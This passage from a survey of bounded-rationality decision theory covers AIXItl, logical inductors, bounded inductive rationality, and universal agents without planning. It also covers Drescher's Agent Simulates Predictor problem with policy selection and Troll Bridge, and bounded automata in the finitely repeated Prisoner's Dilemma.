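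## Can one procedure do as well as every rival with the same resources?

Every modal decision theory fails on some fair problem, because someone can build a two-door problem whose payoffs depend on which door the theory would choose. A more modest aim is to choose a class of rivals with limited resources, such as all programs up to a certain length or running time, and look for one procedure that does almost as well as each of them in the long run. That procedure usually needs more resources than its rivals.

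Randomised weighting, the method for following experts, already achieves this for a finite list of rivals. Suppose the experts are all the programs of 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰, but the bound on regret contains only the natural logarithm of this number, which is about 69. After a million rounds, the average regret is at most 0.006 per round. Competing with so many programs therefore takes little data but a lot of computation, because the method has to run every program in every round.

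### AIXItl

No program can compute the choices of AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, which instead chooses among programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. A cycle is one action and the observation and reward that follow it.

Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its own value, meaning the future reward it would earn on average under AIXI's weighting of environments. A program that exaggerated would win every comparison, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate. It works as follows:

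1. Before the first cycle, go through every string of a chosen length P, and check whether it is a proof that some program never overestimates its value. Keep the programs of at most l bits that have such a proof.
2. In each cycle, run all these programs for up to t steps. If a program has not finished by then, count its estimate as 0.
3. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest estimate.

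The theorem guarantees that, after any history, the estimate behind AIXItl's action is at least as high as the estimate of any program in the class. This does not guarantee that AIXItl earns as much as every rival. If one program has a value of 0.5 and can prove it, while another has a value of 0.9 but can prove only 0.2, AIXItl follows the first. Hutter doubts that a sophisticated program could produce good actions without somehow justifying them, but accepts that turning this justification into a proven estimate in reasonable time may be impossible.

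The running time per cycle is of order t × 2ˡ. If l is 100 and t is 1,000 steps, this is about 10³³ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 million years to choose one action. 100 bits hold only about 12 characters of text, and every further bit doubles the time. The search for proofs happens only once and takes time of order P² × 2ᴾ. P is normally much larger than l, so the search would take far longer than any realistic number of cycles.

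Hutter found a way to avoid the factor of 2ˡ for problems with an exact specification. The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* starts with a slow program that solves the problem. It searches for proofs that another program computes the same function within a stated time, and runs the program with the lowest time bound found so far. The proof search takes an enormous amount of time, but that time does not grow with the size of the input. An agent in an unknown environment has no exact specification to start from.

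### Logical inductors

An agent often needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove or refute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Each day, a slow process proves more theorems, as a community of mathematicians might, and traders buy and sell shares at that day's prices.

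One measures a trader's profit by valuing its shares in every way that is logically consistent with the theorems proven so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

For example, suppose a share in a statement costs 50 cents and a share in its negation costs 40 cents. A trader who buys one of each pays 90 cents for a guaranteed $1. If this mispricing recurred with new statements forever, the trader's profit would grow without limit. If it happened only a thousand times, the trader would gain $100, which the criterion allows.

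Garrabrant and colleagues construct such prices by combining the traders into one "supertrader", which includes more of them each day. For any trader, one can find prices at which it would not trade, so each day the algorithm sets prices at which the supertrader would not trade.

Consequently, if no polynomial-time program can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. If it stayed near 15 cents, a trader could sell one share for each digit and gain about 5 cents per share on average.

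Logical inductors also learn patterns before proofs are available. Suppose a program always outputs an even number but takes much longer on larger inputs. The price of "the output for input n is even" on day n must approach $1, even if the program won't finish on that input until years later. Otherwise, a trader could buy these shares every day at a discount. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues more generally that a trader could exploit any pattern that a polynomial-time method can identify but the prices don't reflect.

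Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and that the known bounds on its convergence are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimates of how much computation a task will need. The algorithm also does not choose actions. An agent could use the algorithm's probabilities to choose, and some designs consult an inductor that has run only briefly. But the algorithm gets no evidence about the results of actions the agent never takes.

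### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this difficulty by judging an agent only by the rewards it receives. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a finite number of options and a reward between 0 and 1. It chooses an option and estimates the reward. The rivals are "hypotheses", programs that also recommend an option in each round and promise a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

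- **No overestimation:** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage:** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by taking options it recommends. The total shortfall of the rewards below the promises in these tests must grow without limit.

Suppose the agent can take a sure reward x or a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise. Assume it cannot predict these digits better than chance. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and promises x. The agent always receives x when it follows this recommendation, so its estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. Since the bet earns 0.5 on average, tests will not discredit this hypothesis, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument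 applies to any promise below 0.5.

The agent is not allowed to overestimate, so it must earn these amounts. If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent must earn at least 0.55 on average, which it can do only by betting almost every time x is 0.3 and taking the sure reward almost every time x is 0.6.

An auction produces an agent that meets both conditions. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to the amount in the account. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so one with a bad record can eventually be tested again. If the hypotheses are all those computable in time of order g(t) in round t, the agent needs time of order g(t) × q(t), where q(t) can grow as slowly as one likes but must grow without limit.

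No agent with the same time limit as these hypotheses can cover all of them. If one could, a hypothesis would have enough time to run the agent's program, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it could never test the hypothesis. This argument requires only that the agent often has at least two options and an estimate below 1.

The extra running time may be small, but the auction can take an extremely long time to find a good hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an allowance of 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Suppose hypothesis 1 always promises and earns 0.5, while hypothesis 1,000 promises 0.9 and would earn it. Hypothesis 1,000 can't win until its account exceeds 0.5, which takes about e⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ rounds, a number with more than 200,000 digits.

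An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would reduce the wait to about 60 billion rounds, but it would also give bad hypotheses more to spend. The agent's total overestimation can be as large as the total allowance, which would be about 3,300 instead of 24 over the first million rounds.

### Why not minimise regret?

In Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, an agent that follows a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises $1,000,000 always receives that amount. (The payoffs can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.) An agent that meets Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions must earn this much on average, so it learns to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues report that such agents generally make the same choices as EDT on problems of this kind.

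An agent that minimised its regret would instead learn to take both boxes, because the open box would have added $1,000 in every round.

In some problems, a deterministic agent can't avoid regret. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a sure 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure reward and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the sure reward has a regret of 0.5 per round, yet it cannot earn more. Their agent learns to take the sure reward. An agent with a source of randomness that the environment can't predict could keep its average regret close to zero, but Oesterheld and colleagues see no reason to require rational agents to randomise for this purpose.

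### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a related standard in 2016 for estimating the answers to random questions. Let f(x) be the correct answer to question x, written as 0 or 1, and suppose x comes from a known distribution over questions of size k. A program P outputs a number between 0 and 1. It is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every polynomial-time program Q,

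E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k)

where E is the average over questions and ε(k) becomes negligible as k grows. Squared error rewards honest probabilities. If 30% of a set of questions have the answer 1 and no fast program can tell them apart, the best output for all of them is 0.3.

In cryptography, for example, some functions are believed to hide one bit of their input so well that no polynomial-time program can guess it from the output noticeably better than chance. If so, the program that always outputs 1/2 is an optimal polynomial-time estimator of the hidden bit, with an error of 1/4. A program with unlimited time could find the bit and have no error, so the uncertainty comes only from limited computation.

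Kosoy and Appel prove that an optimal estimator exists whenever a program can quickly generate random questions together with their correct answers. The estimator receives a number, j, that sets its time budget. It tests the roughly j programs that are at most log₂ j bits long on generated examples and uses the one with the lowest error. A useful program of 1,000 bits is therefore tested only when j reaches about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

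The guarantee in this theorem applies on average over budgets. At some budgets, a rival with a little more time may do much better. But the error is always between 0 and 1, so it can fall by 0.01 at most 100 times as the budget grows. Budgets at which extra time makes a large difference must therefore be rare.

### Universal agents without exhaustive planning

AIXI plans by searching all possible futures. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own behaviour instead. It assigns weights to policies as well as to environments and updates both as it acts. For each action, it calculates the expected reward from taking that action now and then behaving as predicted. It takes the action with the highest expected reward and uses that choice as further evidence for predicting its later behaviour.

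Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. They assume that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers, and that its shortfall isn't much larger after actions it rarely takes. They consider the second assumption plausible but do not prove it. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

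*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that doesn't model the environment. It predicts the total reward over the next H steps for each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but sometimes acts at random. Since it learns an action's total reward only after H steps, it uses N separate predictors, where N is at least H. If N is 12, for example, one predictor learns from steps 3, 15, 27 and so on.

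Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best possible. The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that each predictor must give positive weight to the correct distribution of totals. They use the same method to prove a similar result for Self-AIXI without the assumption that Catt and colleagues left unproven. But to meet the grain-of-truth condition in general, they rely on a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. Their theorem therefore shows that an agent can do well without planning, but not that it can do so with realistic resources.

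### What long-run guarantees leave out

A guarantee about the long run allows any finite number of mistakes. An agent could choose at random for its first 10¹⁰⁰ rounds, then start the auction, and still meet both of Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions. Asymptotic bounded optimality similarly allows the agent a machine that is faster by any constant factor, as Russell and Subramanian acknowledge. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify how an agent should best spend ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem, so they settle for learning in the limit.

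Learning in the limit is not enough when a mistake is irreversible. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stops forever. It has no time to learn from its failure to recharge, so he concludes that it needs some built-in ability to survive.

Exploration makes this problem worse. Kim and Lee cite a result by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy can come within ε of optimal performance in every computable environment when ε is less than 1/4. AIQI therefore needs random actions. Suppose it has two actions, one of them fatal, and acts at random 1% of the time. It takes the fatal action with probability at least 0.5% per step, so its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is below 0.7%. This does not violate the guarantee, because no policy can earn anything once the agent is dead, so its policy is then as good as the best one.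 Catt and colleagues mention a proof that agents that meet some of the strongest long-run standards "die with certainty".

Comparisons with rivals can also mislead if the rivals' actions would have changed what happened next. Suppose an agent always defects in 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit for tat. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent earns 1,004 points. Always cooperating would have earned only 3 against the moves the opponent actually made, so the agent has no regret. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, it would have earned 3,000, because the opponent would have cooperated too.

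AIXItl has a related difficulty because it can switch programs in every cycle. Hutter compares this to taking over a chess game from another player, whose strategy may be hard to continue. A program that would have played well from the first move can be of little use in a position another program created. He expects switching to cause less trouble when the task is split into separate episodes, such as a series of games.

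Oesterheld and colleagues avoid comparisons with rewards the agent never received, but their agents consider only the current round and ignore how a choice will affect later decisions, including whether it will lead to a trap.

### Measuring work as well as length

AIXItl also shows why a program's length is a poor measure of the resources it needs. Its code is short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of l, t and P, but each action takes an enormous amount of computation. *From Grind to Grasp* therefore measures work separately. It defines a system's "grasp" as the levels of performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed limit on the length of any extra input.

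A short program can sometimes save a lot of work. Suppose each cell in a row contains 0 or 1, and at every step it becomes 0 if it equals its right-hand neighbour and 1 if it does not. Finding a cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulating every step takes 524,800 updates. But the contributions of the cells in between cancel out, so the answer depends only on the cell's original value and that of the cell 1,024 places to the right. A program can therefore find the answer just by reading along the row and comparing those two values.

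The paper also describes a search for such shortcuts. The search tries every routine up to a chosen length on a set of training tasks and keeps the one that needs the least total work. It alternates each routine's steps with those of a slow method that is certain to finish, so no trial runs forever. The number of routines still grows exponentially with their length, but the search happens only once, while AIXItl reruns its programs in every cycle. On the training tasks, the chosen routine never needs more total work than the slow method alone, but it may not save any work on other tasks.

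## Why can more computing power lower an agent's payoff?

Extra computing power usually doesn't hurt an agent, because the agent can ignore results it doesn't need. But more power can lower its payoff when a predictor responds to how the agent will use those results. Gary Drescher devised the standard example, a variant of Newcomb's problem, and Slepnev published it in 2011 in the first post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page.

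In Drescher's variant, the predictor can't simulate the agent. It knows only which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power the agent has. The agent is powerful enough to simulate the predictor completely.

Suppose the agent follows UDT and runs the simulation, learning whether the closed box is full. It then assigns the prediction a probability of 1 whichever action it considers, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the simulation, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker UDT agent that couldn't simulate the predictor would treat the prediction as depending on its own choice, so it would take one box and get $1,000,000.

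This is surprising because UDT was designed to avoid such losses. If the boxes were transparent and the predictor were accurate, UDT would take one box whatever it saw, because agents with that policy usually find that box full. In Drescher's problem, the agent learns whether the box is full by calculating instead of looking. UDT, as usually formulated, does not condition on observations, but it does condition on the results of its calculations.

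### Swapping the proof systems

Two formal models of the problem give the agent and the predictor different axioms and different limits on the proofs they can search. The agent and the predictor each have the other's source code. Like modal UDT, the agent looks for a proof that some action yields the best payoff, $1,001,000, then tries $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 in turn. It takes both boxes if it finds no proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the closed box only if it finds a proof that the agent will one-box.

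In the model called "agent trusts predictor", the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N, while the predictor searches PA proofs of any length. The agent therefore has stronger axioms and the predictor has more computing power. The result depends on a lemma. If ZFC has a short proof that a program A stops within about N steps, it also has a short proof that

A takes one box if and only if PA proves that A takes one box.

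One direction holds because ZFC proves that PA is sound, so anything PA proves about A is true. The other holds because a proof in PA can list every step of A's run and derive its output. Such a proof can be very long, since a program that runs for N steps may fill N symbols of memory, and recording its memory after each step could take around N² symbols. The agent can't search through proofs that long, but it only needs to find the short argument that such a proof exists.

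With the lemma, ZFC proves that if the agent takes one box, PA proves that it does, so the predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000. The agent finds no proof of anything better. If ZFC proved that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, for example, the agent would take both. PA would then prove that it does, the predictor would leave the box empty, and ZFC would have proved something false. So the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

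The stronger axioms matter because PA can't prove its own consistency. An agent limited to PA could prove that its one-boxing would be provable in PA, but it could not rule out that the predictor would first find a false proof of two-boxing.

The "agent simulates predictor" model swaps the two systems. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent uses PA with a halting oracle, so it can find out whether a proof of any length exists. The lemma now applies to the predictor, whose run is short. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that the box is full by tracing the predictor's steps. The agent then proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and takes both. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that too, and the best payoff the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both boxes, so it again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes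 in either case, so the predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

### Is the agent's distrust to blame?

The swap gives the agent more computing power but takes away the axioms that let it trust the predictor. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that a predictor using ZFC forecasts correctly. One could argue that such an agent is right to take both boxes.

Restoring the agent's trust in ZFC would not help it. Suppose it keeps the halting oracle and also gets axioms strong enough to prove that ZFC is consistent. If the predictor filled the box, the agent could still prove that the box was full, and it would take both boxes. But the predictor fills the box only after proving in ZFC that the agent takes just one, and ZFC proves only truths, so the box is again empty.

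| Agent | Predictor | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, proofs up to length N | PA, any length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| PA, any length | ZFC, proofs up to length N | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Stronger than ZFC, any length | ZFC, proofs up to length N | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The agent therefore loses because it can establish what is in the box and acts on the best payoff it can prove. The successful agent in the top row benefits from being unable to trace the predictor's search.

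The loss doesn't depend on the arbitrary length N either. Jessica Taylor suggested a version in which neither side has a limit on length. It replaces PA with PA+Π₁, which adds to PA every true statement of the form "every number n has property φ", where a program can check φ for any given n. The consistency of PA is one such statement. A halting oracle can determine what ZFC proves, but determining what PA+Π₁ proves requires a second-level oracle.

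By a similar lemma, ZFC proves that any statement built from statements of this form with "and", "or" and "not" is true exactly when PA+Π₁ proves it. One direction holds because ZFC can prove that PA+Π₁ is sound. Conversely, if the statement is true, its true universal parts are axioms of PA+Π₁, and each false one has a counterexample that PA can check. An agent that runs modal UDT with ZFC therefore takes one box against a predictor with PA+Π₁. If the two swap systems, the agent takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty, even though it now has the more powerful oracle.

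### Deciding before thinking

The agent could avoid the loss by deciding early, with a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor could follow its reasoning. Vladimir Nesov suggested this soon after Slepnev's post, but the versions of UDT at the time had no way to represent a decision to stop thinking. While searching for a proof about one-boxing, such an agent could not use the fact that it would need only a fraction of its resources.

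*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) turns the idea into a procedure using a logical inductor, the algorithm whose prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Let Pₙ stand for the inductor's probabilities after it has run for time n. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Run the inductor for a short time f(n), much less than n.
2. Use the probabilities P_f(n) to pick the policy π with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes Pₙ as input and outputs an action.
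3. Run the inductor on to time n, and take the action π(Pₙ).

The agent uses the early inductor to choose a policy for how it will use its later knowledge. For example, if f(n) is √n and n is a million, the agent commits to a policy after 1,000 steps and spends the rest of its time working out the information that policy needs. It also sometimes tests a policy picked with pseudorandom numbers that the early inductor can't predict. From this exploration, the agent learns what the policies lead to, and so comes to take a $10 note over a $5 one.

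In Drescher's problem, the predictor can be the same kind of inductor as the agent, but with less time. More computing power then no longer goes with weaker axioms, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger proof systems. If the predictor runs for 100,000 steps and the agent for a million, the agent ends up knowing exactly what the predictor did. An agent that simply maximised expected utility under Pₙ would take both boxes, and the predictor would learn to expect this.

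But at step 1,000, the policy-selecting agent doesn't know the prediction yet. It knows that the predictor will have time to work out which policy it picks, so it expects the box to be full if it picks a one-boxing policy. It picks such a policy and follows it even after learning what the box contains. The exact policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box when it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent does best by taking one box with a probability just above 95%, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predicted probability of one-boxing, the agent always takes one box.

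### A coin that is really a calculation

Policy selection also handles counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth an average of ($10,000 − $100)/2, or $4,950. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100. An agent using UDT still pays, because UDT evaluates the policy from before the toss.

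The coin can also be a mathematical fact. Suppose "heads" means that the trillionth digit of π is even. An agent that calculates this digit and finds it even knows that no possible world contains the $10,000. If it conditions on its calculations, it therefore refuses to pay, even though it would have agreed before calculating the digit.

A policy-selecting agent pays if calculating the digit takes longer than f(n). When it picks its policy, it still assigns equal probability to the digit being odd or even, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. If the early inductor has already learned the digit, the agent refuses to pay.

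Making f grow more slowly lets the agent accept bets on more of these coins, but it then picks its policies with less developed beliefs. If f(n) is √n, the early inductor gets 1,000 steps once n reaches a million. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, it gets 1,000 steps only when n is about 10³⁰¹. Demski considers this a real trade-off. An agent that accepts such bets even on very easy calculations has to take some plainly absurd possibilities seriously.

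In some problems, f also has to be small so that the agent chooses its policy before it is sure it exists. Suppose a designer builds an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting but would rather plant than never have existed, so a policy of planting looks best only while it is uncertain whether it exists. If its initial data already include its own existence, no choice of f will make the early inductor uncertain about it.

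### Troll Bridge

Picking the policy earlier doesn't help in the Troll Bridge problem. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 10, staying put 0 and an explosion −10. The agent should cross whenever it isn't exploring.

An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous never learns otherwise. It crosses only when it explores, and each time the bridge blows up. But Demski argues that an agent with sensible initial beliefs also ends up refusing to cross, because it can reason as follows:

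1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. An inductor that has run for long enough takes account of such a proof, so the agent would not cross by choice. It must be exploring.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.

So if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove it outright. It then crosses only when exploring, and its experience never contradicts the proof.

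A slower-growing f only postpones this, because the early inductor still reaches the argument eventually as long as f keeps growing. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, a slower-growing f solves more cases.

Demski presented this argument as an unchecked sketch, and a commenter doubted it, proposing a test case in which a trader that favours crossing starts with 90% of the money in the inductor's market. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a statement is proved, this trader loses its influence when the proof appears. He conceded that the argument might fail for an inductor whose prices only move quickly towards what has been proved.

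### Choosing when to choose

The early inductor has to run long enough to form sensible beliefs, but not so long that it learns the fact the agent would do better to ignore. Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because it provides no way to decide when to stop the inductor. This problem is more serious here than for agents that search for proofs in ever stronger systems, because those agents can always use a stronger system if they have one, whereas here either raising or lowering f can lower the payoff.

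One commenter on Demski's post proposed letting an even earlier inductor, run for time f(f(n)), decide how to use the one that runs for time f(n). Another replied that extra levels protect better against learning too much, but give more power to a selector that knows very little. An agent can have too little information or too much, so no general rule can avoid both dangers without already specifying which information to use. Some choices of f may still turn out to work well on the problems agents meet.

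### Is two-boxing correct?

Defenders of causal decision theory can accept everything above and still recommend taking both boxes, because the closed box is already empty when the agent acts and taking it alone would earn nothing. *Newcomb University* lists their usual replies to the objection that one-boxers end up richer. One is that such an agent only ever has poor outcomes available, so choosing the least bad one is not a failing. They can also accept that someone who expects to meet many such predictors would benefit from becoming a different kind of agent beforehand.

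In the formal model, the prediction depends on the agent's program, although the agent that simulates the predictor can't make use of this. If we replace the agent with a program that always takes one box, ZFC has a short proof of what the program does, so the predictor fills the box. The model therefore does not support some early critics of the problem, who compared the predictor to a rock. On their view, the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and the agent has simply had the bad luck to meet an empty box.

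Extra computing power doesn't lower the best score available, because the simple program would still earn $1,000,000 on the most powerful machine. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, a bounded-optimal program loses nothing here by moving to a faster computer. An agent loses if it uses the extra power to find the best response to a prediction made by a predictor that anticipated this.

### Is the problem fair?

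Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor's forecast depends only on which action the agent takes. Chris Leong points out in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* that this defence doesn't apply to Agent Simulates Predictor. If two agents both take one box, but one decides by a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, only the other receives the million.

Slepnev replied that Drescher's problem isn't fair in spirit. It fits none of the three classes of fair problems he had defined, which use one-player games, programs with a halting oracle and formulas of provability logic. He had not found a satisfactory class made up of ordinary programs.

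Another reply is that the problem is fair over a long series of instances if the predictor is a logical inductor that can see how all the earlier ones turned out. If the agent keeps following one policy, the predictor eventually learns it, however complicated the agent's code is, and payoffs then depend only on the policy. But this fairness holds only in the limit, so an agent could still receive unfair payoffs for a very long time.

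The definition suggested earlier, which lets payoffs depend on the action and on a measurable resource, nearly covers the single case. A predictor that can follow any calculation of up to N steps would reward agents who take one box within N steps. But real predictors may not work this way. For example, a program that counts to a trillion and then takes one box runs for a trillion steps, but its final answer has a short proof.

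Some participants care less about the label than about whether similar situations occur. In a bargaining game from the same discussion, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The UDT agent can simulate the person exactly. The person can't simulate the agent, but reasons that it will predict a 9 and respond with a 1. The person writes 9 and gets $9, while the agent gets $1 despite being the better predictor. An agent that couldn't predict the person might have held out for $5.

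### What if the agent meets the predictor repeatedly?

Kosoy doubts that the one-off version is a reasonable test. She once joked about a "predictor" that is a single line of code that always defects, with a comment claiming it defects only because it knows the other player will. An agent can't be blamed for failing to make such a program cooperate, and a sufficiently weak predictor is not much different. She prefers to ask what a learning agent would do if it met the predictor many times.

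Whether a powerful agent converges to one-boxing or two-boxing depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can model it well, discovers that one-boxing for long enough leads to full boxes, and converges to one-boxing. If the predictor reads only the agent's source code and ignores what the agent does, the agent converges to two-boxing.

Demski objected that this relies on the agent caring about later rounds. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the agent took one box last time. Taking both gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round, so the agent takes both if it values the next round at less than a thousandth of the current one. But this agent would still prefer to have been predictable from the start. An agent facing its last such predictor is in the same position, and if everyone knows which round is the last,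 the incentive to take one box can disappear from the earlier rounds too, working backward from the last.

Kosoy answered that an agent that cares so little about the future gets what it wants when it takes both boxes, and that it would make a commitment if the predictor could see it. She also questioned how a weak predictor could be right in the first round about a much stronger agent, since the agent could work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but would have no reason to.

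He proposed that the agent spend part of its thinking time practising on smaller versions of the problem. It might then notice that agents that decide early do better, and decide early itself. But it might notice this too late, when the predictor could no longer follow its reasoning.

Kosoy then described a repeated game that combines both ideas. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds only if the agent runs no programs that need a lot of computation. The agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates too. No other hypothesis it learns guarantees a higher payoff, so it eventually acts on this one. This works only if the agent considers hypotheses in which its own computations affect the world.

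The example uses hypotheses that describe only part of the environment and guarantee a minimum payoff. Kosoy later developed this approach into a theory called infra-Bayesianism. She said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the theory basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar paradoxes. In the repeated game, however, the agent succeeds by learning from experience that heavy computation lowers its payoff. An agent that meets such a predictor only once would have to learn this some other way.

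### Which information should the choice depend on?

An updateless agent does not have to avoid learning things, as Yudkowsky argues in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024). In his view, learning means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted, so information should not harm the agent. In Drescher's problem, such an agent could simulate the predictor out of curiosity and still take one box.

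Martín Soto agrees, but argues that this moves the difficulty to the agent's past self. Before it has thought much, the agent must decide which later information its actions will depend on. Letting them depend on more information helps it respond well to its circumstances, but also lets others exploit its responses, as the person who writes 9 does. Which effect matters more depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and no rule gives the right answer for all beliefs.

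Agents with different beliefs may therefore commit to incompatible policies. Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other, and each is initially confident that committing to go straight will make the other swerve. Both commit before thinking further, and they crash. Soto adds that making all the agents more intelligent may not prevent this. As a Go program improves, beating a human gets easier for it, but beating a copy of itself does not. Similarly, more capable agents can find better ways both to cooperate and to take advantage of each other.

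One participant in the discussion proposed that an agent should condition on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. This agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and would still take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. It would lose some money on muggings with mathematical coins, which the participant expects to be rare. It would also take both boxes in Drescher's problem, since it learns the prediction by calculation. Soto doubts that other agents would respect this rule, because an agent that commits before calculating can gain an advantage over one that doesn't. An agent could try to offset this disadvantage with its own commitments, but it would have to choose them before doing the thinking that would show whether they were wise.

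This debate tends to conflate exploiting existing coordination with creating new coordination. *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, defends the idea that parties who can't communicate could still cooperate by reasoning about each other. A commenter on the post argues that updateless policy selection is the best way to exploit coordination that already exists, such as that between one agent's actions in different possible situations, but that it doesn't create coordination between agents who have never considered each other. The commenter thinks creating it requires each agent to start letting some new computation influence its policy, such as a shared contract in the form of a program.

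The agents would sign the contract because of their values, usually without knowing what it would later require them to do. By signing, they would give up part of the updatelessness that protects an agent in Drescher's problem. The commenter offers this as a sketch, and notes that it seems strangely difficult to let agents pursue their own goals while they are still working out how to coordinate.

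## What happens when every player is limited?

When several players have limited resources, changing one player's limit can change what the others should do. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for a known number of rounds. Suppose each player earns 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. Both players should defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round can't influence the last one, so they should defect in that round too, and the same reasoning continues back to the first round. Players without limits therefore defect in every round, although people in experiments often cooperate.

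### Automata that can't count the rounds

This argument works only if players can tell when the last round has come. As a finite automaton, tit for tat has one state that cooperates and one that defects, and the opponent's last move determines which comes next. In a four-round game, two copies of tit for tat cooperate throughout and earn 12 each.

The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate three times and then defect, which earns 13. An automaton needs four states to do this, because if it entered the same state twice while its opponent kept cooperating, it would repeat the same moves and never reach the defection. An automaton with three states can defect only in other patterns, such as in the last two rounds, and earns at most 11 by doing so. So if both players have two or three states, tit for tat is a best reply to itself. The lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* pose the same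 question for n rounds and automata with at least two but fewer than n states, and the answer is the same.

The answer depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earned 5, a two-state automaton that alternated between cooperating and defecting would earn 13 against tit for tat. Constant defection remains an equilibrium, so the limit makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Abraham Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that cooperation is possible even when the automata are large enough to count the rounds. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* shows that, for any positive whole number k, if the number of rounds N is large enough and both automata have between N^(1/k) and N^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. With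 k = 10, for example, each automaton may have as many as N¹⁰ states, and each player still earns an average of at least 2.9 per round.

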